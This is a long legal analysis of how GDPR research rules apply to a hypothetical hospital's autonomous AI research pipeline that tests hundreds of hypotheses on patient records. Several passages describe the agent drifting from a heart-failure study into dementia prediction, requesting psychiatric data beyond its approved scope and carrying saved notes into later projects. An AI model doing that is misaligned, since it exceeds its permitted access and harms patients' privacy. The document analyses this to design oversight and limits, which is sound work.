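Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles*, studied what happens when a rich health dataset becomes easy to analyse. The dataset was NHANES, a US government survey that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and whose data anyone can download. They searched the literature systematically for papers that used NHANES to link a single predictor to a single health condition, and found 341 from the previous decade. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, compared with 190 in 2024 by 9 October.

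In a subset whose statistics were also checked, only 13 of 28 reported associations with depression remained significant after a correction for false discoveries. Some papers used only certain survey years or groups of participants without a clear reason, which can be a sign that researchers tried several selections and kept the one that gave a significant result.

The study is good evidence that easily repeated analysis can fill journals with weak findings, but weaker evidence about automated pipelines. Suchak and colleagues inferred the role of AI from the sudden growth in papers and their shared template, and did not establish how each paper was written. Their search also targeted the formulaic design, so the counts do not show how common poor work is among all NHANES papers.

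A well-run pipeline may even do better in this comparison. When many separate teams each test one association, readers can't tell from any single paper how many tests the field has run. A pipeline that runs all 1,200 tests logs the full number and can correct for it. But if it split the results into 60 short papers, each with one significant association, it would reproduce the NHANES problem inside one hospital.

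Poor statistics would not automatically disqualify the hospital's work as research. The EDPB's factor concerns the approach, and plenty of research done by people uses uncorrected tests and is still research. A regulator would have a better argument against research status if the hospital had no plan, did not correct for multiple tests and could not say how many analyses the software had run.

### Ethics approval before the hypotheses exist

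The EDPB understands ethical standards to cover respect for human autonomy, consent to take part in research, transparency, accountability and oversight. It does not prescribe one form of review, although the drug company in its model example submits a research plan to an ethics committee. An agent can write an application that mentions all these standards, but the hospital has to show that the study followed them.

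A committee can approve a study without seeing its hypotheses, because exploratory research would otherwise be impossible. It then approves a procedure, so it can judge the objective, the patient group, the tables the agent may open and the rules for publishing results, but not the harm a particular hypothesis might do. For example, a finding that links heart failure to psychiatric treatment in a few postcodes could stigmatise the people who live there, even if nobody could identify any patient.

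In an example from the EDPB, a public education agency makes pupils' records available to researchers under a law that sets the conditions. Researchers must still submit a plan for each project stating which data they will use and why, and they also need ethical approval to use data on pupils' health. By analogy, a committee could give the pipeline standing approval but require a separate application before any study accessed psychiatric records.

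For the heart-failure study, two approvals would probably work best. The committee would first approve an exploratory stage on a limited set of variables. The pipeline would then stop while researchers chose a shortlist, and the committee would review the shortlist and any request for more sensitive data before the confirmatory analysis. The study would take several weeks instead of a weekend, which removes much of the appeal of automation. The hospital could save some time by agreeing beforehand which changes are too minor to need a second review.

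A single early approval is risky because the details that change later are often important. The experts who revised CARIS's ethics documents often changed outcome definitions and the rules on whom to include, so a committee that had approved the first version would have approved a noticeably different study.

### Results that others can check

According to the EDPB, research should aim at verifiable results and leave its hypotheses, methods, data and conclusions open to criticism, normally through peer review. Researchers should share the results now or later, although they may protect trade secrets and intellectual property. The hospital in the example has saved its code and queries, so another team could rerun the statistics. Rerunning the agent is harder because a language model may choose different variables the second time, and the vendor may have replaced the model by then. The hospital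 should therefore also keep a record of the agent's choices, the model version and the prompts.

A vendor's secrecy could be a bigger obstacle to counting the work as scientific research. The allowance for trade secrets limits how widely researchers must share results, but if a hospital cannot explain how the software picked 40 variables, critics have little to examine. Omitting analyses that found nothing would have a similar effect, because readers could not tell how selective the paper was.

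A second AI agent's review of the draft does not replace outside criticism, because the agent may be too lenient, as the AI judge of the CARIS reports seems to have been. The hospital can open the work to criticism without publishing patient records, for example by letting independent researchers check it inside a secure processing environment.

### Researchers who see only the final draft

The EDPB uses "autonomy" to mean that the research team works free from undue pressure, whether from funders, the scientific community or the researchers' own prejudices. The team should be free to define its questions, choose its methods and publish its results. Software that acts without supervision does not make research autonomous in this sense and, if anything, raises the question of whether a team exercised any of these freedoms.

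The vendor may also have influenced the work, through default settings that favour some questions or a language model that reproduces the assumptions of the literature it learned from. The EDPB expects a team to be open about remaining uncertainties, gaps in knowledge and assumptions that could affect its results. A hospital could meet this expectation by recording the defaults it accepted and showing that the vendor could not steer the findings towards its own products.

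The people who process the data should also have academic or scientific qualifications in the field, such as a PhD or proven experience. An agent has neither, even if it scores well on medical examinations. The hospital would have to rely on the EDPB's alternative, which allows research under the supervision of qualified researchers. The draft does not specify how close that supervision must be.

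A hospital could argue that reading the final draft is enough human involvement for the work to count as scientific research. Senior scientists often delegate the analysis to junior colleagues and first see it in a manuscript, and their laboratories are still considered to be doing research. A cardiologist also needs expertise to read the pipeline's paper critically and reject its weak claims.

The comparison with junior colleagues is of limited help because they usually have some scientific training, answer for their own conduct and can explain why they dropped an analysis. A draft leaves out most of the choices that led to it, including failed analyses and discarded patient groups. In the Taichung study, experts caught the questionable hypertension cases because they had their own reference cohort to compare with the agent's. A careful reader of the manuscript might have questioned the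 definition in the methods section but could not have known how many people it affected.

The timing of the review also counts against the hospital. By the time the cardiologist opens the draft on Monday, the pipeline has already read the psychiatric prescriptions. The cardiologist can withdraw the paper but can no longer prevent the processing that the research rules are supposed to justify. The EDPB also refers to research conducted under supervision, which more naturally means oversight during the work.

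Reviewing only the final draft is therefore probably not enough, though no court has decided the point. Approving every query would be safer, but the wording does not seem to require it. A defensible middle course is for a qualified researcher to approve the plan and the permitted data, choose which hypotheses to pursue, and compare the log with the draft. The hospital should also be able to show that this person had the time and authority to stop the run.

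### Aims and contribution to knowledge

The research must aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, but it can also have commercial aims. In one of the EDPB's examples, a start-up studies bias in generative AI with a university and publishes the results, but can still use them commercially. By contrast, a retailer that analyses its customers' purchases to improve its marketing is not doing scientific research, because its marketing staff do the work, it shares the results with nobody, and it aims only to help the business.

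A hospital that wants to publish what it learns about heart failure would easily meet this factor. If it ran the same code on the same data only to forecast bed occupancy, it would be closer to the retailer. The hospital must supply the aim and record it, because a statement of purpose that the agent generates in a draft doesn't establish the hospital's aim.

The last factor is whether the work could add to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way. The EDPB tells controllers to judge this from the goal in the research plan, so a study that finds nothing can still qualify. Independent experts can assess the study's merit, for instance when a team applies for a grant. A pipeline can search the literature for earlier answers, but novelty alone is a weak test. A database with 40 variables and hundreds of diagnoses contains thousands of variable-diagnosis pairs that nobody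 has studied, mostly because there was no reason to study them. The hospital should be able to explain why an answer would matter to cardiologists or patients.

### Data preparation and saved notes

The EDPB also treats preparing data for a study as scientific research, as long as this work has a clear scientific research objective. This includes identifying relevant data, then extracting, filtering, grouping and pseudonymising them. When the agent assembles its heart-failure cohort, the hospital can therefore treat that step as part of the research.

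The notes that the pipeline saves for its next run are harder to classify. Instructions for reproducing the heart-failure study are part of that study, but a patient-level file kept in case it becomes useful has no clear research objective yet. The EDPB accepts databases that hold data for future projects, but expects criteria for what data they include, which projects may use them and who may have access. An agent's working folder rarely has such criteria, so the hospital would have to write them.

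### Competing definitions in new legislation

The Digital Omnibus, which the EU institutions are still negotiating, would put a definition of scientific research into the GDPR's articles for the first time. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) quotes the Commission's version, which covers research that contributes to scientific knowledge or applies it in novel ways, aims to increase society's knowledge and wellbeing, and follows the ethical standards of its field. The definition itself does not mention method, independence or verifiable results.

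The member states first removed this definition and then wrote a stricter one. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note dated 17 April, attributes the new version partly to the EDPB's Guidelines, adopted two days earlier. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate from June, gives a fuller text. The wording may have changed before the Council agreed its position in October.

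The UK has already amended its version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, so that scientific research includes any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether public or private, commercial or not. Public-health studies count only if they are also in the public interest. The Act does not change an EU hospital's duties under the EU GDPR, but it could affect a British partner in the same project.

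| Text | Independence | Method and results | Commercial research |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDPB draft Guidelines, April 2026 | A factor, together with qualified researchers | Systematic method, ethical standards and verifiability are factors | Allowed |
| Commission proposal, November 2025 | Not in the definition | Ethical standards only | Allowed |
| Council of the EU draft, June 2026 | Required | Systematic method, ethical standards, and verifiable and transparent results required | Allowed |
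| UK Act, 2025 | Not in the definition | Work that can reasonably be described as scientific | Allowed |

The Commission's version would be easier for an automated pipeline to satisfy. Its recital mentions a systematic method and high quality, but a recital only guides interpretation. The Council's June draft is closer to the EDPB's factors. It is stricter in one way, because a study must meet every element of a legal definition, whereas the EDPB lets a controller justify a missing factor. The June definition does not require qualified researchers. It does require research to be conducted "in an autonomous and independent manner", but the recital links independence to freedom from undue pressure. That fairly clearly rules out any argument by a vendor that software qualifies because it is autonomous.

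Civil society groups have questioned whether the law needs a definition of scientific research. *Assessment of the first draft*, by the European digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the Council's early decision to delete the definition. EDRi argues that a wider definition would widen every research exception, and that companies could then present commercial data reuse, including AI development, as science. EDRi thinks extra safeguards would not solve this, because more organisations could still claim the exceptions. The concern applies more to the Commission's text than to the Council's June draft. EDRi also understates how broad the current law is, since Recital 159 already includes technological development and privately funded research.

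Wyber, writing from the perspective of researchers, universities and libraries, argues that deleting the definition would leave regulators and courts to decide case by case what counts as scientific research. The Parliament's two lead members have proposed opposing texts. Aura Salla's follows the OECD's template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's limits research to autonomous work in the public interest and drops the sentence on commercial interests.

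Other amendments would state either that developing and testing AI systems can be research or that it cannot. The heart-failure study should count as research under either version, because it uses AI as a tool to study a disease. Excluding AI development could cause difficulty for a pipeline like CARIS, which trains prediction models as part of its clinical research. If a hospital's main result is a trained model, regulators would have to decide whether the hospital had studied heart failure or developed an AI system.

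Research organisations want a legal definition of research but have asked for changes. Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus*, published on 27 November 2026, welcomes the progress in the Council's mandate. It asks legislators to define research by its nature and methods, regardless of its expected contribution to innovation, and to recognise basic, exploratory and reproducibility research explicitly. This would benefit automated pipelines, which are well suited to exploring data and repeating published analyses. They would also have to meet the rigorous methodological standards that Science Europe wants to keep.

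Another complaint is that definitions of research are inconsistent. In response to the EDPB's consultation, bioethics groups in Toulouse asked how the EDPB's concept of research fits with the Omnibus definition and with other laws, including the AI Act. They also asked why the draft cites a proposal that legislators have not adopted. Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's Digital Omnibus Means for Researchers* points out that the Commission's proposal defines scientific research differently in the GDPR and in the Data Act, an EU law on access to data.

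### The AI Act's research exemption

The AI Act does not apply to systems or models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A pipeline that a university hospital built only for its own studies could fall within this exemption. A commercial agent that also writes discharge letters or plans staff rotas could not, even if one customer used it only for research. The Act also exempts research and testing on AI systems before they reach the market or enter service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

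The AI Act's research exemption leaves the GDPR's rules in place. A hospital with an exempt pipeline is still a controller and needs a purpose, a lawful basis and safeguards for the patients whose records the software reads. It must also argue separately, on the six factors, that its work is scientific research. This is because the exemption depends on what the system is for, while the GDPR's research rules depend on why the hospital is processing the data. The same research-only pipeline could run both a well-planned cardiology study and a bed-occupancy forecast, and only the study would have a good claim to the research rules.

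## Purpose limitation when hypotheses come after the data

If the heart-failure study is scientific research, the hospital can reuse records it made for treatment, but it still has to say what the research is for. That is harder when the software wrote all 300 hypotheses after the run started.

Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b) GDPR, requires a controller to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process the data later in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. The Court of Justice (CJEU) explained both requirements in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), case C-77/21. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server fault in 2018 and copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but forgot to delete the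 copy. Almost 18 months later, an ethical hacker gained access to data on around 322,000 people and told the company. Hungary's regulator fined Digi about €248,000.

According to the CJEU, a controller must identify its purposes by the time it collects the data, and state them clearly. Anything it does with the data afterwards, including Digi's copying, is further processing, but compatibility matters only if the purpose has changed.

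The heart-failure hospital collected its records to treat patients, which was a specified purpose. It did not have to foresee a heart-failure study when a nurse wrote down a blood pressure in 2019, so the hypotheses don't break the rule merely by being newer than the data. Most research on existing records works this way. The difficulty lies in the second purpose, the research itself, which the hospital has to settle before the pipeline opens the records. Otherwise it cannot choose a lawful basis, tell patients about the new use or judge which data the study needs.

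The rules are stricter for data that a hospital originally collects for research, for example from volunteers in a long-term heart study. Research is then the primary purpose, so the hospital has to describe it when it recruits the volunteers.

### Hypothesis, project or area of research

The law is less clear about how precise the research purpose has to be. *Purpose definition as a crucial step for determining the legal basis* (Becker, Chokoshvili and colleagues, 2024) notes that the GDPR does not define "purpose", and that neither it nor the EDPB's guidance at the time explained how narrowly a controller must specify one. The EDPB's 2026 draft helps, though mostly in passages about consent and storage. For the heart-failure study, the purpose could be each hypothesis ("certain antidepressants raise the risk of heart failure"), the project's objective ("find factors that predict heart failure")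 or an area of research ("cardiology").

The main argument for treating each hypothesis as a purpose is that a hypothesis shows which data are necessary. A hypothesis about antidepressants, for example, justifies opening prescriptions but not postcodes. A patient could also understand it and decide whether to object. But the hospital would then have 300 purposes by Sunday, each with its own paperwork. Exploratory research would be nearly impossible, although the EDPB allows it to start from an objective. The EDPB has also described a purpose as the aim of the processing. A hypothesis is a guess at the answer, and the aim stays the same if the guess is wrong.

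Describing the purpose as an area of research would suit a pipeline much better. The EDPB accepts this description as sufficient for broad consent and for storing data for later projects. A controller can define the area by field, such as oncology, or by expected outcome, such as better treatments from genetic research. The area can be wide. In one example, a network of university hospitals asks patients to consent to research across a range of named medical disciplines, partly because many patients have several illnesses at once. Under broad consent, a project may even take an unforeseen direction, as long as it stays within the area and within what patients could reasonably expect.

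In both situations, though, the controller names a research area because the specific projects do not exist yet. The hospitals in the example still put each project through independent review and an ethics committee before anyone uses the data, and the EDPB expects extra safeguards to make up for the vague purpose. A hospital about to start a pipeline already has a project, so it has less justification for naming only a research area.

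The project's objective is probably the right level at which to specify the purpose, though no court has decided the point. The EDPB describes researchers settling their precise purposes after collecting the data, for instance when they draft or finalise a research plan, and such plans are written for projects. It also gives two tests for the wording of a broad consent that seem useful for any research purpose. The controller should be able to tell from the wording which data are necessary, and people should be able to understand what it covers.

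The purpose "find factors that predict heart failure" is understandable, but it does little to limit which data are necessary, since almost anything in a hospital database might predict heart failure. A better purpose would be "find which prescribed drugs and existing illnesses predict a first diagnosis of heart failure in adults". This would include psychiatric prescriptions and exclude postcodes, without limiting how many hypotheses the pipeline could write.

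The hospital can revise its first wording of the purpose. A controller usually specifies the purpose before designing the processing, but Becker and colleagues note that it can sometimes do the two iteratively, using a first version of the purpose to identify the operations it needs, and then using those operations to make the purpose more precise. An agent could help with this while it has access only to the database schema, before anyone opens a patient record.

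### What the presumption of compatibility does

A controller that wants to use data for a new purpose, and has neither consent for it nor a law that authorises it, normally has to apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4). It must consider at least:

- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned
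- the nature of the data, in particular whether they include health data
- the possible consequences for people
- safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation.

The CJEU reads these criteria as requiring a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the purposes, so that the new use does not depart from people's legitimate expectations. It indicated that Digi's test database would meet them, because errors in customer data could disrupt the service customers had signed up for. It also noted that nothing in the case file suggested the data were sensitive, an argument a hospital could not make about patient data.

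Under the GDPR, research with safeguards in place is presumed compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, so it is exempt from the compatibility test. A hospital therefore does not need to show a close link between treating someone for depression in 2021 and using their data to study heart failure in 2026.

The presumption also applies between research projects. In another EDPB example, a research institute collects social media posts to study a dialect. It then reuses them to develop an app that helps people spell in the dialect, so that it can study how their writing improves. The institute needs no compatibility test for the second project.

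The same holds when one controller shares data with another. If a second hospital asked for the heart-failure dataset for its own research, the first hospital would be further processing the data by providing them, but neither hospital would have to apply the compatibility test. Both would still need a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception.

Compatibility is only one of the conditions for lawful reuse. In *Digi*, the Court left open whether the original lawful basis carries over to the new use, an omission that a commentary published by Lexxion describes as regrettable. National law may add conditions for health data. The hospital must also check whether the safeguards chosen for treatment are adequate for research, since access rules designed for doctors on a ward may not suit software that can read every record within days.

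### Where research ends

The presumption of compatibility applies only to research uses. A controller that collected data for research must apply the compatibility test in Article 6(4) before using them for something else, and so must a hospital that moves from research to another use of its care records. The test compares the new use with the purpose for which the controller first collected the data. For the hospital, that purpose is still treatment, even though the records have since been used for research.

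Suppose an insurer asks for the study's risk scores for individual patients, to set premiums. Pricing insurance is almost certainly incompatible with the original purpose of treating patients. The two purposes are only weakly linked, patients gave the information in confidence, and some of them would pay more or lose cover. Pseudonymisation would not help much, because an insurer has to know whose premium to change. However, if the published paper contains no personal data, the GDPR's purpose rules do not prevent the insurer from using the general risk factors it reports, even if patients would dislike that just as much.

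Product development is harder to classify, since even the dialect institute was building an app. A hospital and a vendor that build a tool for predicting heart failure, test it by scientific methods and publish its error rates could well stay within the presumption. If the vendor uses the same records to tune the tool for a particular customer, it is doing ordinary commercial work and has to apply the compatibility test. The hospital's bed-occupancy forecast would also need that test, but it might pass because planning beds is closely linked to treating patients.

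### Keeping data for the next study

A pipeline usually works on a copied extract of the records, much like Digi's test database. The hospital will have its own reasons, often legal ones, to keep the original records for years, but those reasons do not justify keeping the copy. The CJEU held that Digi could not keep its test database for longer than it needed to run the tests and correct the errors. Digi argued that it had left the data there by oversight, but the Court held that this was irrelevant. A hospital that finds a forgotten patient file in an agent's working folder would be in the same position, even if no employee had known that the file existed.

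Article 5(1)(e) permits longer storage for research, with safeguards, even after the original purpose is complete. The EDPB accepts that researchers will typically need to keep data for peer review and verification, and that results may lead to new projects that need the same data. If the hospital cannot yet name the next project, it can describe an area of research instead, but "scientific research" with no further description is not enough.

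The future research must also be reasonably foreseeable for the field concerned. The hospital must explain how it intends to use the data, but it doesn't need a complete research plan. It must decide which categories of data the later projects are likely to need, taking particular care with health data, and regularly review whether it still needs them and in what form. It must also set the storage period, or the criteria for it, before the processing starts. A justification written after the pipeline has saved the file would be too late.

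Keeping the data "in case it is useful" would fail these conditions. Keeping it for three years for research on heart failure and related heart disease in adults, limited to 25 listed variables and reviewed yearly, would have a good chance of meeting them. The hospital would have to justify including psychiatric prescriptions in the list, and their usefulness in the first study would support this but would not be enough on its own.

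### How a heart-failure study becomes a dementia study

An agent can change the subject of a study through a series of steps that each make sense. The AEPD treats this as a failure to control the agent's reasoning. If that reasoning drifts, the agent may plan tasks that no longer serve the purpose, process more data than it needs, or infer new categories of data about people. Extending the heart-failure example a little past the first weekend shows where the purpose changes.

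When the pipeline opens the records, the purpose changes from treatment to research. The GDPR presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose, so the hospital needs no compatibility test. Before the run, it needs a written objective, a lawful basis, an Article 9 exception and safeguards, and it has to deal with its duty to inform patients.

*The agent requests psychiatric prescriptions.* The purpose has not changed, because the agent is still looking for predictors of heart failure, so purpose limitation does not block the request. The hospital must check whether the study needs these data, under the principle of data minimisation, and whether its risk assessment covered them. If the data were not on the approved list, a person should decide whether to allow the query before it runs. The AEPD's examples of behaviour that may call for human approval include access to a database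 outside the agent's scope of work.

Suppose the agent notices that patients on antipsychotic drugs who develop heart failure often have a dementia diagnosis too. This may be because doctors prescribe these drugs to some people with dementia, and both dementia and heart failure are common in old age. If the agent uses the diagnosis to correct its estimate of the drugs' effect on the heart, the purpose is still the same. The hospital can also report the pattern as a lead for other researchers.

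If the agent starts to predict dementia, the study has a new question and, under the narrow objective suggested above, a new purpose. A practical check is to look at the outcome variable. The project is the same if dementia helps to explain heart failure, but it is probably a different project if dementia is itself the outcome. This is only a rule of thumb, since an objective that covered "heart failure and its consequences for the brain" would include both.

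Dementia research is still research, so the presumption applies and the hospital again needs no compatibility test. But it should stop the run, write down the new objective, check that its lawful basis and Article 9 exception cover it, and return to the ethics committee. The hospital must also tell patients about a new purpose before it starts processing their data for that purpose, unless an exception applies. If it relies on broad consent for cardiology alone, it would have to ask patients again. The agent could also label undiagnosed patients as probable dementia cases based on their prescriptions, which would create new health data about people who may not know that anyone suspects they have the illness.

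*The notes influence the next project.* The hospital's next study is about kidney disease, and the agent's notes include the advice that psychiatric prescriptions improve predictions. The advice identifies nobody, so the GDPR does not apply to the note. The agent follows the advice and opens the psychiatric tables for the kidney study. The two projects have separate and properly specified purposes, but the choice of data for the second came from the first, and nobody has asked whether a kidney study needs psychiatric data. The hospital has to justify its use of the data separately for each project. The AEPD points out that content an agent stores in long-term memory can feed into what it generates later, so such a loop can also reinforce mistakes.

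If the notes include a patient-level file, reusing it for the kidney study is further processing. The presumption can cover this reuse only if the hospital was entitled to keep the file. This is one reason to keep an agent's memory separate for each project.

The log would show a series of reasonable queries, and none of these steps might look like a change of purpose. Someone would have to compare them with a written objective to notice that the subject had changed.

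### Whether open-ended goals empty the rule

On one view, the research rules already accommodate hypotheses generated by software. Nobody has to know the hypothesis when collecting the data, exploratory research may begin from an objective, and the presumption of compatibility removes the need for a compatibility test when one research question leads to another. Human researchers also get ideas from data and follow them up, so it is hard to see why an idea should need more legal justification because software generated it.

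Critics doubt that purpose limitation still limits anything once the goal is open-ended. The mismatch Fenwick and colleagues see between agents and the GDPR supports this doubt. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, find a similar problem in the EU AI Act. In their view, the Act assumes that developers and users can meaningfully bound a system when they deploy it, which they consider a fragile assumption for agents that act and adapt on their own. Their argument concerns a different law, but purpose limitation also depends on someone setting limits beforehand.

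The objection is serious because a vague goal can be combined with the presumption. If the hospital gives its purpose as "improve patients' health through research", every medical question falls within it. Even if a question fell outside it, the presumption would make the new use compatible as long as it is research. Neither half of the rule would then restrict what the pipeline does with the records inside the hospital.

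Practical limits used to hide this weakness. A cardiologist with a vague protocol could follow up only a few questions, because each took weeks of work, and other people usually heard about the project along the way. A pipeline can test 300 hypotheses in a weekend at little extra cost, so the wording of the purpose now has to set some of the limits that time and money used to set.

The accommodating view is right about hypotheses but does not justify a vague objective. The presumption settles only whether research is compatible with the original purpose. The research still needs a description, and the EDPB does not accept "scientific research" as a sufficient one for either consent or storage. It would be odd if a hospital could open 200,000 records on a description too vague to justify storing them. The critics are right to object to vague goals, but the hospital can avoid them by giving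 the agent a bounded plan.

### What a bounded research plan would contain

The education agency in the EDPB's example asks researchers for a plan of the data they will use and why. A plan for a pipeline also has to state what the software may decide for itself and when it must stop. For the heart-failure study it could specify:

- the objective, in one sentence that names the outcome and the patients, such as a first diagnosis of heart failure in adults
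- the tables and variables that the agent may use, with a reason for each group and the form of the data, for example pseudonymised
- the freedom the agent has, such as writing any hypothesis about drugs and existing illnesses, up to a maximum number of analyses
- the changes that count as a new project, including a new outcome, a new group of patients or a new table of sensitive data
- the person who decides on such changes, and what happens to the run in the meantime
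- the files that survive the study, for how long and for which area of research
- the uses that are excluded, such as insurance pricing and the vendor's own product work, with matching terms in the vendor's contract.

The plan's objective specifies the purpose, and its list of changes shows when the hospital has left that purpose and must check the new one. The 300 hypotheses need no individual approval for purpose limitation, because they must fall within the range the plan defines.

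The limits have to be built into the software, because a document alone would not stop an agent. The AEPD recommends lists of permitted services and data sources for each processing activity. It also suggests that people could set the main steps of a task and let the agents work out the detail within each one. In the heart-failure study, the hospital could fix the sequence from cohort to analysis to draft and block any query to an unlisted table. A change of outcome is harder to catch, because the dementia diagnoses may already be in a permitted table. The software could compare the outcome in each analysis script with the one in the plan and pause if they differed.

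A plan can also be too broad. If a hospital lists every table and describes the outcome as "any disease", its plan is no more specific than the vague goal. This is more likely when the agent drafts the plan and a busy researcher signs it, because the agent has little reason to exclude data that might be useful later. An ethics committee or data protection officer is better placed to ask why each table is included.

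The plan will sometimes delay a useful finding. The software could test the dementia lead in minutes, but the test would first need a new objective and a decision by the hospital, which might take several weeks. A human researcher who made the same discovery during an approved heart-failure study would normally face the same wait.

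## The lawful basis for using health data

Even with a bounded plan that states the purpose of the heart-failure study, the hospital needs a lawful basis under Article 6 GDPR and an exception to Article 9's ban on processing health data before it can open the records. The Court of Justice confirmed in C-667/21 that both are required. That December 2023 judgment concerned a German medical service that had assessed whether one of its own employees was fit for work. The Court held that the service needed an Article 6 basis even if an Article 9 exception covered the assessment.

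Controllers often get the lawful basis wrong. In its comments on the EDPB's draft Guidelines, the Luxembourg National Data Service cites a 2026 report on GDPR enforcement in which an insufficient legal basis was again among the most frequent reasons for significant fines. The Service adds that the right basis depends on the controller's nature and mandate as well as its purpose. A public and a private hospital could therefore need different bases for running the same pipeline on the same question.

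### What carries over from treatment

The presumption of compatibility supplies neither permission. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes compatibility and lawfulness as "distinct and cumulative requirements".

Recital 50 seems to support the opposite view, because under it compatible further processing needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection. On the EDPB's cautious reading, a controller may keep its original basis for research only after checking that it also suits the research.

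That check often succeeds if the original basis was a public interest task or a legitimate interest, and is most likely to fail if it was consent or a legal obligation. For example, a law that requires a hospital to keep medical records for ten years covers storing them but not searching them for predictors of heart failure. A private clinic that relied on its contract with the patient would also need a new basis, since it can treat that patient without doing any research.

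Whether the heart-failure hospital can treat patients and study their records on the same Article 6 basis depends largely on the law that set it up. A university hospital probably can if that law gives it the tasks of care, teaching and research, but a district hospital whose law mentions only care probably cannot.

The Article 9 exception is less likely to carry over to research. Hospitals usually process patient data under Article 9(2)(h), which covers diagnosis, care and the management of health services by people bound by professional secrecy. It does not cover research, so the hospital may already have an Article 6 basis when the pipeline starts, but it will almost always need a different Article 9 exception.

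### Consent to an area of research

Explicit consent can serve as both the Article 6 basis and the Article 9 exception. In the EDPB's view, being a patient does not in itself prevent someone from consenting freely. But a hospital should not rely on consent from people whose illness severely impairs their capacity to give it, and it cannot refuse treatment to people who decline unrelated research. In one example, an institute studying a neurological disease asks a patients' organisation who is able to consent, then excludes those who are not. Consent would be an awkward basis for pursuing the dementia lead from the heart-failure study, because the patients it concerns most are the least able to consent. Some national laws allow a relative or guardian to decide for them.

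Consent to take part in a study, which ethics rules often require, is separate from consent to the use of personal data. A form that satisfies an ethics committee may be too vague for the GDPR, especially where the use of health data requires explicit consent. The patients in the Taichung hypertension study had given written consent, but a European hospital in the same position would have to check what the form covered before relying on it. The hospital can ask for both consents on one form if patients can clearly tell them apart.

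Consent must normally be specific, which is a problem when nobody yet knows the hypotheses. One solution is broad consent, which several controllers can rely on and which can cover collecting, storing and sharing data as well as the later projects. In return, the EDPB expects controllers to publish detailed information about each project as it develops, for instance on a webpage, and to offer updates, such as through a newsletter. They should also consider an independent oversight body that reviews new projects, a neutral trustee who controls access to the data, an expiry date for the consent, and a tool that lets patients choose between projects.

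The network of university hospitals in the EDPB's example uses several of these. Patients consent to the hospitals collecting new treatment data for five years, after which the hospitals must ask them again. If the network adds a medical discipline, it informs patients and asks whether they agree.

Broad consent remains valid when a machine generates the hypotheses, but its limits become harder to respect. Before each project starts, the controller should check that it falls within the area of research covered by the consent and within what patients could reasonably expect. A human team might need to do this once or twice a year. The pipeline wrote 300 hypotheses in a weekend. If one in fifty fell outside cardiology, it would have run queries for six hypotheses outside the consent before staff returned on Monday, and deleting the results afterwards would not make those queries lawful.

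The hospital could automate part of the check using ICD-10, the international classification of diseases. Codes beginning with I cover diseases of the circulatory system, including heart failure (I50), while dementia codes begin with F or G. A pipeline that relies on consent for cardiology research could block any analysis whose outcome lies outside the I codes and refer it to a person. This would catch the dementia study but not every analysis that patients might not expect. For example, the hypothesis that cocaine use weakens the heart muscle has a cardiac outcome, yet patients who agreed to "heart research" may not have expected software to search their records for drug use. The EDPB suggests consulting groups that represent patients about such expectations, which is easier to do for a list of permitted topics than for each hypothesis.

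Dynamic consent deals with surprises by having the controller ask patients about each project, or each stage of one, once its purpose is known. This works well if researchers meet the participants regularly, as in a long-term cohort study. For 200,000 former patients, collecting answers would take weeks, and the people who replied might differ from those who did not in ways that distort the results. It would be more practical for the hospital to combine the two, exploring less sensitive variables on broad consent and asking again before a confirmatory study that needs psychiatric data. Whichever form of consent it chooses, the hospital has to stop using a patient's data on that basis if the patient withdraws, so it must be able to find that person's records in every file the pipeline has made.

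### A task in the public interest

A university hospital does not have to ask 200,000 people for consent if a law gives it the task of doing research. Article 6(1)(e) allows a controller to process personal data where necessary for a task in the public interest, if EU or national law lays down the basis for that task. The law can authorise research in a field without specifying the methods or anticipating the hypotheses, so it makes little difference whether a cardiologist or an automated pipeline wrote the hypotheses.

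The EDPB's examples of such laws differ a good deal. Section 4 of Finland's Data Protection Act permits processing that is necessary for scientific research and proportionate to the public interest pursued. Sweden's Higher Education Act makes research part of state universities' mission. The Italian provisions deal with health surveillance systems and disease registries, so a hospital could not assume that they cover an open-ended search through ordinary care records.

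Private bodies can also use the public task basis if the law covers their activities. Finland's research provision is not limited to public authorities, but a private company could hardly rely on the mission of Sweden's state universities. A vendor that only hosts the pipeline as a processor does not need its own public task, because it works under the hospital's basis.

Automation makes it harder to show that processing is "necessary". The hospital must be able to explain why its task requires each kind of data, but the agent may have requested a variable only because it improved a prediction. A law that authorises research on heart disease also does not authorise the software to move on to unrelated questions. As with purpose limitation, the practical answer is to tie the plan to the statutory task before the run.

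### Legitimate interest in three steps

Article 6(1)(f) gives a controller a lawful basis without a statute or anyone's agreement if the controller pursues a legitimate interest, needs the data for it, and establishes that patients' interests and rights do not override it. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their own tasks, which excludes many university hospitals. Suppose, then, that a private foundation owns the heart-failure hospital.

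The hospital should have little trouble showing a legitimate interest. In C-621/22 (2024), a case about a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' data to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that even a commercial interest can be legitimate if it is lawful. The EDPB accepts scientific research as a legitimate interest whether or not anyone profits from it. The interest must be real and reasonably precise. "Finding predictors of heart failure" is precise enough, but "finding whatever is useful in our records" is too vague.

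The weekend run begins to fail at the necessity test, which requires the hospital to ask whether it could reach the same aim with less intrusion. The pipeline requested postcodes as a stand-in for poverty, but the hospital could have converted them into five bands of deprivation and kept the postcodes out of the dataset. Likewise, the class of a psychiatric drug might have served as well as its name, dose and every prescription date. The agent did not look for less revealing data because nobody had told it to.

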